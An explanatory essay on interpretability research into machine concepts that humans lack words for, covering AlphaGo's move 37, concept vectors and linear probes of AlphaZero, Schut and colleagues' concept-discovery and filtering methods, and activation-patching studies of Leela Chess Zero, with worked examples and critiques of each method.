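# Discovering machine concepts that humans have no words for, from AlphaZero to language models

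## What a machine concept is and how it can differ from human ones

A neural network learns a task by adjusting many internal numbers until its outputs are good, and nobody specifies which distinctions it should draw. Some of the distinctions it learns match ones people already make, such as whether an animal has stripes or whether a king in chess is in danger. Others may match nothing people have a word for. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have looked for these unnamed distinctions and tried to name them and teach them to human experts. The best-known work uses board games, where programs outplay every human and researchers can usually check with a strong engine whether a move was good.

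### Move 37

The standard example comes from Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game resembled a familiar shape, the "shoulder hit", but was farther from the edge of the board than players normally put it. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalls that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. AlphaGo had begun its training on games between human experts, and it calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose that move, according to a page on Google Arts & Culture. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes Lee as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

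A program can find a surprising move without a new concept, simply by calculating further than people can. The explanation is then a long line of moves that anyone could replay. The main developer of KataGo, a freely available Go program, argues that this does not explain AlphaGo's move 37 in a LessWrong discussion, *What was so great about Move 37*. In his account, the move involves no critical tactics. The ways the game could continue are fairly obvious, and a player chooses the move only on a feeling that the resulting shapes will be good to have on the board 50 or 100 moves later. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before searching any continuations. On this account, the professionals of 2016 lacked a particular way of judging positions. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) draws the same inference more cautiously,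 suggesting that AlphaGo may have had a general concept, some pattern on the board, that motivated the move and that people had not thought of.

Move 37's reputation is larger than its effect on the game. Hassabis calls it decisive, but the KataGo developer reports that modern programs' evaluations change little around it and that both sides had other moves about equally good. He also places the intuition behind it on a continuum with that of top professionals, who find moves strong amateurs would never consider. Move 37 is therefore a good illustration of a machine concept but weak evidence for one. A single move cannot show which general concept produced it, and Hewitt and colleagues say that concept is still not understood.

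### Concepts, activations and concept vectors

To go beyond anecdotes, researchers need a definition of "concept" that does not depend on human words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge. By "knowledge" they mean information that helps to solve a task and that one learner can pass to another, and by "unit" they mean that irrelevant information has been removed. In their example, a person who has learned what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds. The learner need not be human, so knowledge that only other networks can learn still counts. A machine concept is a concept that a trained network represents and uses, whether or not people share it.

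A machine concept must exist somewhere in the network's computation. A network computes in layers. The input (a picture, a sentence, a chess position) enters as a list of numbers, the first layer turns that list into a new one, the second layer works on the result, and so on to the output. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. One can treat them as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number.

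A concept vector is a direction in that space. If **z** is the list of activations and **v** the concept vector, the sum *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … measures how far the activations lie along the direction, and so how strongly the concept is present. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google and a co-author of both works just named, helped develop a method for finding such vectors from examples. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) gives the example of "striped". People collect pictures of striped things and run them through an image-recognition network. The researcher uses the resulting activations to find a direction that represents "striped", and can then test whether the network's classification of an image as "zebra" is sensitive to it.

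All this assumes that networks store concepts as linear directions. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but point to a surprising amount of empirical support from several domains. They acknowledge that a search for directions may miss concepts that a network encodes in a more complex way.

### How AlphaZero works

Most of the evidence on machine concepts comes from AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Unlike AlphaGo, which started from human games, AlphaZero started from only the rules, so any concepts it has were not copied from people.

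The first of AlphaZero's two parts is a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the expected result of the game. The network in the chess studies has 20 main layers. Each produces 256 numbers for every square of the board, which makes 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations per layer.

The second part is a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position, it follows a line of possible future moves, called a rollout, favoring moves to which the network gives a high probability. It then uses the network's estimate of the position it reaches to update its estimates of the moves that led there. The search repeats this process, each time with somewhat better information about which moves to explore. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 rollouts before each move. For most of the game, it then plays the move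 that the search has visited most often.

AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. The training procedure adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those the search produced and its estimates come closer to the games' actual results. The search plays slightly better than the network would alone, so the network improves by imitating it. The improved network then makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

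Because the network and the search do different jobs, researchers may need to look for concepts in both. A concept may be visible in the network's activations for a single position, or it may appear only in a plan, when researchers compare the rollouts that the search favours with those it rejects.

### The sets H and M

In a 2022 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Kim introduced the picture that the field still uses. It has two overlapping circles, H for what people have a representation for and M for what machines do. The overlap contains shared concepts, H − M contains concepts that only people have, and M − H contains machine-only concepts. Kim placed move 37 in M − H. She aimed to enlarge the overlap, and the talk's abstract, *Beyond interpretability*, proposes to do so through a language that would let people learn from AI.

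Schut and colleagues argue that interpretability research has mostly tried to fit machine concepts (M) into their overlap with human ones (H), with limited success. They also distinguish three possible sources of superhuman skill: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing human knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. Their work concerns only the last two. Because computing power can be enough to outplay every human, a program's winning record alone does not prove that it has any machine-only concepts (M − H).

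Shared and machine-only concepts are harder to separate in practice than in a diagram. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that seem shared would turn out to differ on careful inspection. They cite the "sentiment neuron", a single activation in a language model that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The label can obscure the systematic ways in which the neuron probably differs from the human notion of sentiment. Whether such a concept belongs to the overlap or to M − H depends on how close a match one requires. It also depends on the date, because H grows as people learn new concepts. Go professionals have practised with strong programs for years, and some may now have the intuition that their predecessors lacked in 2016.

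Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts narrowed as machines approached human performance and will widen as machines surpass it. This is plausible for systems that learn without human data, as AlphaZero did. It is less certain as a general rule, because superhuman performance can come from computing power as well as from new concepts.

### Three ways to lie outside human vocabulary

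"People have no word for it" covers three different situations, and they call for different remedies.

In the mildest case, a concept has no single word but can be explained in a paragraph. Kim's talk *Alignment and Interpretability* gives the example of the Korean word *jeong*, roughly an affection that develops only over time. She could explain it to a foreigner only by describing a good deal of Korean culture. Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. Without a short word, a concept is less convenient to use and harder to combine freely with others. For example, someone who had to describe a house each time would be unlikely to come up with "houseboat" or "courthouse".

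A harder case is a concept that people can learn from examples but not from a description. KataGo's developer considers move 37 an example. He doubts that anyone could explain it in words in a practical way, and thinks that modern professionals acquire the relevant intuition through practice and feedback. His view does not strictly contradict what Hewitt and colleagues concede, since a description might exist in principle and still be useless to a learner. Schut and colleagues relied on this kind of learning when they showed grandmasters chess positions and left them to generalise. The journal version of their work, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, suggests that other domains may need new language after all.

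Finally, there may be concepts that people cannot learn at all. The nearest candidates that Hewitt and colleagues offer are adversarial examples, inputs with a small and seemingly meaningless change that drastically alters a model's response. Swapping one insignificant word in a prompt can be enough, and nobody has found a way to reason about why, though this doesn't prove that people could never learn to. Whether a concept can be learned also depends on the learner. Both groups borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can, with help, learn what lies just beyond their present ability, so a world champion may be able to learn a concept that a club player cannot.

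### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

The overlap between machine and human concepts can be measured, at least in chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) did this in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* with linear probing, which starts from a concept that someone has already written as a formula. The formula takes a position and returns a number *c*. For example, *c* might be 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 if not. The researchers took many formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written rules for scoring king safety, mobility, threats and so on, and added 116 of their own for features such as forks and pins.

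They then drew 100,000 human games from a large archive and computed AlphaZero's activations for the positions in them. For each concept, at each layer and at many stages of training, they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the activations that comes as close as possible to *c*. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero, so that the probe had to rely on a few activations and could not do much computing of its own. They scored the probes for graded concepts on 30,000 positions that had played no part in the fitting, with the measure

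*r*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the probe) / (sum of squared deviations of *c* from its mean).

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Two controls tested whether high scores were meaningful. A probe on the raw input showed how much the network's layers had added, and a probe for random numbers showed whether a probe could score well even with no concept to find.

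Many human concepts could be read from the network. For Stockfish's total score, its overall judgement of a position, *r*² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers, from step 64,000 of a million-step training run onward. Whether the opponent threatens checkmate became easier to read from layer to layer, so the network itself looks at least one move ahead, before any search. A second training run gave similar results. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues (2022) report "many strong correspondences" with human concepts, which is striking because the system had never seen a human game it could copy.

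A probe shows only correlation. It may be detecting something that usually accompanies the concept, and it doesn't show whether the network uses the information. A poor fit doesn't prove that the network has an alien concept, either. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score erred most, and found an explanation that any chess player can follow. In all 12 of those that the probe rated too favourably for White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish searches such exchanges to the end, so its scoring formula can ignore a queen that is about to be captured, while AlphaZero's network has to take the capture into account.

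The study was not designed to address M − H. It tested only concepts that people had written as functions, using positions from human games. The variation that the probes left unexplained might reflect machine-only concepts, the penalty on weights, or information that no weighted sum can extract. To find out, researchers had to start from AlphaZero's own choices instead of a list of human ideas.

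The same limit affects AI safety work. Many checks on a model test for something a person has described beforehand, such as a deceptive answer or a known kind of misuse. They may miss a failure that involves a concept nobody has named.

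## Extracting candidate concepts from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues start from AlphaZero's choices, so nobody has to name a concept before looking for it. They collect positions in which the program seems to have learned something late in training. They then solve for a direction in the activations that separates the line of play its search chose from lines it rejected. This produces candidate concept vectors without labels. Some, perhaps many, apply to only one position or represent ideas that people already know, so the researchers then filter them for teachability and novelty.

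The work appeared as a 2023 preprint and as a 2025 journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Both describe broadly the same procedure, but they print one constraint differently, and the article puts the details of the checks on known concepts in a supplement.

### Choosing positions

Most positions in a game are poor places to look for unusual concepts. If Black has just taken a rook and White can take back, for example, every strong player finds the same move. The researchers therefore took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 points apart on Elo, the standard chess rating scale. A lead of that size means an expected score of about 61%. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions gave the highest probability to different moves, since the disagreement might come from something only the stronger version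 had learned. The journal version likens this to contrastive decoding, a technique for language models that compares a stronger model's predictions with a weaker one's.

The filter requires no human opinion about chess, but it has limits. Two networks can disagree simply because two moves are about equally good. The filter also misses anything that both versions had already learned, including any concept unknown to people that AlphaZero learned early in training. The researchers expected concepts learned late to be complex, but they acknowledge that a complex concept need not be new to people.

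### Choosing layers

The researchers also had to choose which of the network's layers to examine. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and put the activations for each group in a separate table, with one row per position. They computed each table's rank, which is the number of independent directions its rows span. If every row were a mixture of the same ten patterns, for example, the rank would be at most ten. They used 17,184 positions, more than any layer has dimensions, so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

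| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Highest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

The gap is widest at layer 19, the last of the 20 main layers (counting from zero), and at layer 23, in the part of the network that produces move probabilities. The search for new concepts focused on these two layers. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more dimensions than the grandmasters' games, so at least 412 independent directions lie outside the space spanned by the human games. The gap does not seem to come from more varied positions in AlphaZero's games, because their rank at the input is slightly lower.

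Rank is a crude measure, though, because it gives a direction that appears faintly in a few positions the same weight as one that shapes every game. The journal version treats rank only as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. The 412 extra directions are a reason to look at layer 19, but they can't be counted as 412 new concepts.

### Static and dynamic concepts

A static concept, such as White still having both bishops, is present or absent in a single position. A dynamic concept appears only over a sequence of positions, because it is the reason for a plan.

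The journal version illustrates a dynamic concept with a position in which White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This reduces the immediate pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The queen move makes sense only as the start of a long manoeuvre. The researchers can describe the concept only roughly, as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board.

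Extracting a static concept that people can label requires only a set of examples. For a concept vector **v**, the sum **v**·**z** = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … measures the strength of the concept in the activations **z**. In the journal version, each position that has the concept contributes the constraint **v**·**z** ≥ 0. The preprint instead requires positions with the concept to score at least as high as positions without it. This condition is more demanding because the activations in AlphaZero's main layers are never negative, so any vector without negative entries would satisfy **v**·**z** ≥ 0 in every position, with or without the concept.

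The researchers used labelled concepts only to validate the method. When they looked for unlabelled concepts, they considered only dynamic ones, for which AlphaZero's own search can replace a person who labels examples.

### Pairing chosen lines with rejected ones

The chosen rollout follows the move with the highest estimated value at each turn. A rejected rollout is another line the search explored, with a lower estimated value or fewer visits. In the example above, a line that begins with the rook capture on h5 would be a natural choice for the rejected rollout.

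A LessWrong post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, calls such pairs contrast pairs. It relates the method to representation engineering, which finds directions in a model's activations and uses them to monitor or control its behaviour. People had to pick the examples for "striped", but the chess method uses the search to sort them, so nobody needs to know what the chosen lines have in common.

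The search may have chosen a line because it increases something, such as the activity of White's pieces, or because it avoids something, such as the loss of a piece. For a line that avoids something, the researchers reverse the inequality, so that the rejected line must score higher. The two lines may also be about equally good and the choice arbitrary, so the researchers ignore pairs with similar values and visit counts.

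Reversing the inequality only changes the sign of the best vector, from **v** to −**v**. The calculation therefore cannot show whether a plan sought safety for the king or avoided danger to it, so someone has to judge that from the positions.

Two lines of play differ in many ways, so the researchers can learn little from a single pair. They therefore compare the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off at the starting position, after one move, after two moves, and so on. The last branch comes five moves before the chosen line ends, so that every comparison covers several future moves. If a concept concerns only the side carrying out the plan, they use every second position.

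### Solving for the vector

Let **z**⁺ₜ be the activations at step *t* of the chosen line, and **z**⁻ₜ,ⱼ those at the same step of a rejected line that branches off at depth *j*. If the chosen line is *T* moves long, the method solves the following problem:

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|

subject to **v**·**z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all *t* ≤ *T* and all *j* ≤ *T* − 5.

The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected line at every step. Subject to these constraints, the method minimises the vector's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which tends to set most entries to exactly zero. The researchers use this sparsity to express the word "unit" in their definition of a concept mathematically, since a vector with few nonzero entries contains little that is irrelevant. The problem is also convex, so it has no false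 minima where a solver could get stuck, and a standard program can solve it even with the 16,384 unknowns of layer 19.

As printed, however, the problem has a useless solution. If every entry of **v** is zero, both sides of every constraint are zero, so the constraints hold, and the total is zero, the smallest possible. Neither the main text nor the appendix of the preprint by Schut and colleagues states how the procedure excludes the zero vector, and the equations in the journal version contain no condition that would exclude it. Since the researchers used nonzero vectors, their implementation must have added something.

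A common remedy is to require the chosen line to score higher than the rejected line by a margin of at least 1. The choice of 1 is arbitrary, because a margin of 2 would double the vector's length without changing its direction. The margin can apply only after the two lines diverge, because before then their positions are identical and no vector can separate them.

### A small example

Suppose a layer has only three activations. At some step, the activations of the chosen line minus those of a rejected line are (1, 0, −1). In other words, the chosen line has more of the first activation, less of the third and the same amount of the second. With a margin of 1, the constraint is

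*v*₁ − *v*₃ ≥ 1.

The smallest possible total is 1, and many vectors reach it. For example, (1, 0, 0) attributes the choice to the first activation, while (0, 0, −1) attributes it to the absence of the third. Any blend of the two, such as (½, 0, −½), also reaches the minimum. A single comparison is therefore not enough to determine why the line was chosen.

Now add a second rejected line, for which the difference is (1, −1, 0). This gives the constraint

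*v*₁ − *v*₂ ≥ 1.

The vector (0, 0, −1) fails because its first two entries are both zero. The blend (½, 0, −½) also fails because it gives a difference of only ½. Of all the vectors with a total of 1, only (1, 0, 0) satisfies both constraints. The chosen line differed from its two rivals in different ways, but its first activation was higher than either rival's, and the method isolated this common factor.

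The example also shows why the researchers minimise absolute values rather than squares. With squares, the best solution would be (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), which spreads the difference across all three activations. Absolute values give a cleaner answer, but it may be wrong, since the network may really have combined all three.

In practice, the constraints determine far less than they do here. Suppose a chosen line is ten moves long and one rejected line branches off at each of five depths. This gives at most 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 40 comparisons for 16,384 unknowns. If the 40 differences are independent, some vector satisfies all 40 constraints with the full margin, even with the labels "chosen" and "rejected" shuffled at random. Finding such a vector is therefore no evidence of a concept. The vector also has to work on examples that weren't used to find it.

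### Validation on known concepts

Schut and colleagues ran this check on labeled concepts. They fitted a vector to some of the examples and measured the share of constraints it satisfied on the rest. The preprint reports that, at layer 19, this share was 0.99 for concepts about pieces, 0.92 for themes from the Strategic Test Suite (a collection of chess positions grouped by strategic idea), and 0.76 for concepts taken from Stockfish (a conventional chess engine).

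A random direction would satisfy half the constraints on average, because flipping the sign of a vector reverses every comparison. The results for pieces and strategic themes are therefore strong, and the average for Stockfish's concepts is about halfway between chance and a perfect score. Individual Stockfish concepts range from 0.0 to 1.0. A share of 0.0, which is worse than chance, may mean that there were very few test examples or that the vector reflected accidental features of the examples used to fit it. The size of the test sets is unclear, because the preprint gives the split between fitting and testing as 80/20 in the main text and 90/10 in the appendix.

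The method can find a good vector from roughly ten examples, which is surprising given the number of unknowns. This suggests that at least some concepts stand out clearly in the activations and that preferring small vectors helps to find them. The main text of the journal version omits these shares and states only that the method finds high-quality vectors from little data.

These results support the method more than they support any particular discovery. In the validation, the method had to recover a concept that people had ensured the examples shared. When it searches for new concepts, the comparisons may not share one. Even if the method can find "rook" from ten labelled positions, it could return a meaningless vector when the chosen line won for several unrelated reasons.

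### Amplifying a vector

A concept vector that passes the test on new examples may still have no influence on play. Like a linear probe, it might track something that only accompanies the real reason for a move. Schut and colleagues therefore also tried amplification. They pushed the activations for a position further along a concept vector, let the rest of the network run, and examined the effect on play. Because amplification changes the activations instead of only reading them, it tests whether the vector influences play.

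Amplification is easiest to interpret when the concept is already known. If a vector stands for an attack on the king, a chess player can predict which moves should become more likely and check whether they do. Nobody can make such a prediction for an unnamed vector, so a change in play shows that the direction affects the network's play, but not what it means. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction also produces activations that no real position would, and the network's play may change for that reason alone. Random vectors of the same length are therefore a useful comparison.

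### How the assumptions can fail

The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, but some simple distinctions do not. Suppose one activation is 1 if White has castled, another is 1 if Black has castled, and the concept is "exactly one side has castled". The positions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the concept, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) lack it. Any direction that ranks both positions with the concept above (0, 0) must have positive *v*₁ and *v*₂, so it gives the highest score to (1, 1), which lacks the concept.

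A later layer may compute "exactly one side has castled" and store it along its own direction, so using that layer can solve the problem. When no such direction exists, the method gives no warning, because with thousands of other activations available it will usually find some vector that fits the examples.

Sparsity further restricts the method, as the journal version acknowledges. The total that the method minimises depends on the axes used to represent the network's activations. A concept that the network spreads evenly over 500 activations is still a direction, but the method will return a different vector if one with a smaller total fits the same comparisons.

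The researchers also look for a single concept to explain each plan, though they acknowledge that a plan may involve several. Suppose a line of play both gains space and shelters the king. A vector for space, a vector for king safety, or a mixture of the two would fit the comparisons. The method returns whichever has the smallest total, which may not be the one that mattered most to the choice. A rejected line can help separate the two ideas, for example if it gains just as much space but leaves the king exposed. Without such a line, the researchers cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

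The requirement that the concept be stronger at every step also rules out some concepts, because many good plans involve a temporary setback. A player who sacrifices a piece to win back more material later is behind on material for several moves, so a vector for material would violate the constraints even though the plan's purpose is to win material. The queen move to c1 poses a similar difficulty because it gives up pressure on the king at first. The method is better suited to concepts that grow steadily through a plan than to ones that increase only at the end.

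### Other ways into a chess network

Researchers can also find candidates in the activations without comparing lines. McGrath and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation to AlphaZero. This technique represents the activations for many positions as sums of a limited number of recurring patterns that contain no negative numbers. It needs no labels either, and it produced several patterns that people could interpret. However, it finds patterns that recur in the activations whether or not they affect a decision. A person then has to recognise a concept in each pattern, so familiar concepts are much easier to notice than unfamiliar ones.

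Other researchers have tried to trace what a network computes to choose a move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The version he studied uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can test which squares matter at each layer. Cruz used only the network that proposes moves, without any search, so any look-ahead had to happen within its layers.

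Cruz's main tool was activation patching. He took puzzles with a single winning move and altered each board slightly, so that the move no longer won. He then ran the network on the original board but replaced the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered board. If the winning move became less likely, the replaced activations had contained information that the network needed. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues had found such effects for the third move of a sequence, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Cruz extended their analysis to the fifth and seventh moves.

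The square where the two boards differed mattered most in the early layers, and the next move's destination square mattered most in the final layers. In the middle layers, the squares of later moves also mattered. For most types of five-move puzzle, patching the square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect. The effect was strongest when each of the opponent's replies landed on the square to which the player had just moved, as in a series of recaptures. It was very weak when the fifth move landed on the square of the opponent's last reply. Linear probes could detect the seventh move, though with low accuracy, and this seems to be near the network's limit.

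Jenner and colleagues traced part of the mechanism to one attention head in layer 12. Attention heads are the transformer components that pass information between positions in the input, in this case between squares. This head carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Cruz later found that the same head is also important for the fifth and seventh moves. Its role varied with the puzzle, and in some types of three-move puzzle no single head had a strong effect.

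Schut and colleagues compare whole rollouts because a plan may not show in one position, but Cruz's work suggests that a network's activations for a single position can already contain part of a plan. For short tactical sequences, it may therefore be possible to find some dynamic concepts without running a search. However, Leela's network differs from the AlphaZero network in the concept study, and Cruz's puzzles have one clear solution, so his results do not show that a network represents slow manoeuvres, such as the queen move to c1, in the same way.

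Cruz also found that a network can represent information that has no visible direct effect on its move. His probes detected the squares of the opponent's replies, the second and fourth moves. But when those replies went to squares that the other moves didn't use, patching those squares showed no significant direct effect. The information may affect the move indirectly, through several parts of the network at once, or the network may not use it to choose the move.

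Some of what the network computes does not reach its output. In 609 puzzles with alternative continuations, Cruz found evidence that the network processed more than one line of play. When he disturbed the squares that belonged to one line, the network often switched to the other. That second line had been available inside the network, but the first had outweighed it before the final layer. Someone who found only the second line in the middle layers might have predicted the wrong move.

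Information about later moves also became easier to detect from layer to layer, until a sharp drop at the last one. Cruz attributes this drop to the parts of the network that produce its outputs, which rely mainly on the next move and make little use of the rest of the plan. The AlphaZero study concentrated on the end of the network, partly because late layers are more likely to influence the move. But if AlphaZero's network shows the same drop, a concept that motivates a long plan could be clearest a few layers earlier, after the network has worked out the plan and before it has reduced it to a single move.

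## Testing whether a candidate concept is teachable and new

Schut and colleagues apply two filters to the candidate vectors. The teachability filter tests whether another network can learn from a candidate's examples. The novelty filter compares how well AlphaZero's games and human games account for the vector. Neither filter requires a human judge, so both can be used on candidates that nobody understands yet.

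### Teaching an earlier version of AlphaZero

The teachability filter follows from the definition of a concept as knowledge that one learner can pass to another. The teaching material is a set of prototypes, positions that show the concept strongly. To find them, the researchers run AlphaZero's search on new positions and look for those where the chosen line again scores at least as high on the vector as a rejected one at every step. In the preprint, they search 30,000 positions and keep the top 2.5%, or 750. They then split the prototypes at random into training and test sets.

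The teacher is AlphaZero itself. The student must understand chess but lack the concept, so the researchers use a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved earlier in training. They choose it by measuring its overlap with the teacher:

overlap = (test positions where both networks give the highest probability to the same move) / (all test positions).

The student is the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2. With 100 test positions, for example, a checkpoint that chooses the teacher's move in 18 would qualify, but one that chooses it in 25 would not. Taking the latest such checkpoint gives a student that plays as well as possible in other respects.

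The researchers then train the student to imitate the teacher's move probabilities on the training prototypes. If the teacher gives move *m* the probability *t*(*m*) and the student gives it *s*(*m*), training reduces the sum over all moves of

*t*(*m*) · log(*t*(*m*) / *s*(*m*)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two networks agree completely and large when the student gives a low probability to a move that the teacher favours. After training, the researchers measure the overlap again on the test prototypes. The student has not trained on these positions, so it cannot improve by memorising them.

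A student might improve after lessons from a much stronger player whatever the lessons contained, so the researchers also train the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. They test both versions on the concept's prototypes and on random positions. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version, shows the results for a student saved after 16,000 training iterations. Training on prototypes improved its play more than training on random positions did, both on the concept's test positions and on random positions.

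The prototypes also improve performance on random positions. If they taught one specific concept, they should help mainly where that concept applies. They seem to be better training material in general, perhaps because the right move in them is harder to find. The evidence for a specific concept is therefore only how much larger their advantage is on the concept's own positions than on random ones. The researchers plot the learning curves with confidence intervals but do not report this difference as a number.

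The student also learned quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it agreed with the teacher as often as a version of AlphaZero that had trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 iterations. (The preprint gives 10,000 to 100,000.) Some of this speed would be expected with any good teacher, because the student is given the teacher's answers and doesn't have to discover good moves through self-play.

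If a candidate passes, its prototypes share something that a network can learn and apply to new positions. The test therefore rules out vectors that fit only one position. Passing does not show that a person could learn the concept, because the student has the teacher's architecture and shares its early training. The test also scores only the first move of each plan, so a student could learn to prefer the queen move to c1 in the earlier example without representing the long manoeuvre that makes it good.

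### What the 97.6% figure counts

According to the journal version, choosing the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2 as the student resulted in "97.6% of the concepts being filtered out". Taken literally, this means that these candidates were dropped before any teaching began, because no suitable student existed for them. The paper does not support reading the figure as the share of concepts that students failed to learn.

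Even on this reading, the rule can remove most candidates only if the researchers also required the student to play reasonable chess. A network at the very start of training chooses moves almost at random, so it would rarely agree with the teacher, and nearly every concept should have some checkpoint below 0.2. The researchers write that the student should understand the game, but they do not state how early a checkpoint they would accept. The main text also gives no minimum improvement that a student had to show after training, so it is unclear how many candidates, if any, failed because teaching did not work.

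If the literal reading is right, most discarded candidates failed because the available students already chose the teacher's move in at least a fifth of the positions. Those candidates may still have been teachable. The discard rate would then measure how often the search finds concepts that weaker versions of AlphaZero already use, and the surviving 2.4% would be concepts that AlphaZero learned relatively late, which are not necessarily new to people.

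### The novelty score

The first evidence of novelty is the rank comparison used to choose layers, in which AlphaZero's games spanned about 5% more independent directions than grandmasters' games at layer 19 and about 3% more at layer 23. This comparison does not show whether a particular candidate depends on the extra directions. It also has no margin of error. Two samples of grandmasters' games would also differ somewhat in rank, and measuring that difference would show how much of the gap could be chance.

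To judge individual candidates, the researchers extract a list of perpendicular directions from each set of activations with a standard technique, the singular value decomposition. Such lists normally begin with the direction that accounts for most of the activations' size. Let **h**₁, **h**₂, … be the directions from human games and **a**₁, **a**₂, … those from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score of a concept vector **v** is

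score = min ‖**v** − (*β*₁**h**₁ + … + *β*ₖ**h**ₖ)‖² − min ‖**v** − (*γ*₁**a**₁ + … + *γ*ₖ**a**ₖ)‖².

The first term is the smallest error possible when rebuilding **v** from *k* human directions, and the second is the same error for *k* of AlphaZero's directions. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild **v** more accurately. Both reconstructions use the same *k* because AlphaZero's larger rank would otherwise give it an advantage. The researchers try several values of *k* and accept a concept only if AlphaZero's error is smaller for all of them.

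As an example with invented numbers, suppose a layer has three activations and the candidate is **v** = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The directions from human games, in order, are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The directions from AlphaZero's games, in order, are (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

| *k* | Error with human directions | Error with AlphaZero's directions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.28 |
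| 2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the researchers tried only *k* = 1 and *k* = 2, they would accept this candidate, even though the human games contain every direction needed to rebuild it. The third activation is just less prominent in those games. A positive score at small *k* therefore shows a difference in prominence. To show that part of a vector is missing from the human sample, *k* would have to equal the full number of human directions, which is 7,857 at layer 19. In describing the method, the researchers refer to "various values" of *k* but don't state the largest.

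The rule can also be too strict. If the human games lacked the third direction entirely and the candidate were (0.8, 0, 0.6), no combination of human directions could supply the 0.6. But at *k* = 1 the score would be 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so the rule would reject a candidate that is partly missing from human games.

The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both, so most of the selection happens before anyone compares the candidates with human games. The high pass rate for novelty may partly reflect where the vectors came from. The researchers fitted them to lines of play from AlphaZero's search, so directions from AlphaZero's games have an advantage over those from human games in rebuilding them. Scoring vectors for familiar concepts, such as space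 or king safety, would show how often the filter passes something people already know, but the main text of the journal version reports no such control.

### From human games to human knowledge

The article's abstract describes novelty as "information not present in human chess games". This puts a concept in M − H, the set of machine-only concepts, only if we also assume that what players know shows up in their games.

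Players know many ideas that they seldom use. A grandmaster may see a long-term sacrifice and reject it because time is short or a simpler move is good enough to win. Schut and colleagues note that people play to exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy, while AlphaZero is trained to get the best result against itself. Some of the differences between AlphaZero's games and human games may therefore come from different aims. Opening books, published analysis and coaching also contain knowledge that could easily be absent from a sample of 17,184 positions.

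The novelty filter can also err in the opposite direction by discarding a concept that no human had, since a pattern can occur in a human game without either player noticing it. And because the comparison uses AlphaZero's activations throughout, it treats two human ideas as identical if they produce the same activations.

The researchers considered asking people whether a concept is new, but had two reasons to avoid it. Almost any complex chess idea will resemble a general one that players know, such as sacrificing material or creating a long-term weakness, but it can still be new in the specific positions where it applies. They also argue that describing a concept in ordinary language will always make it sound familiar, because the words bring existing ideas to mind.

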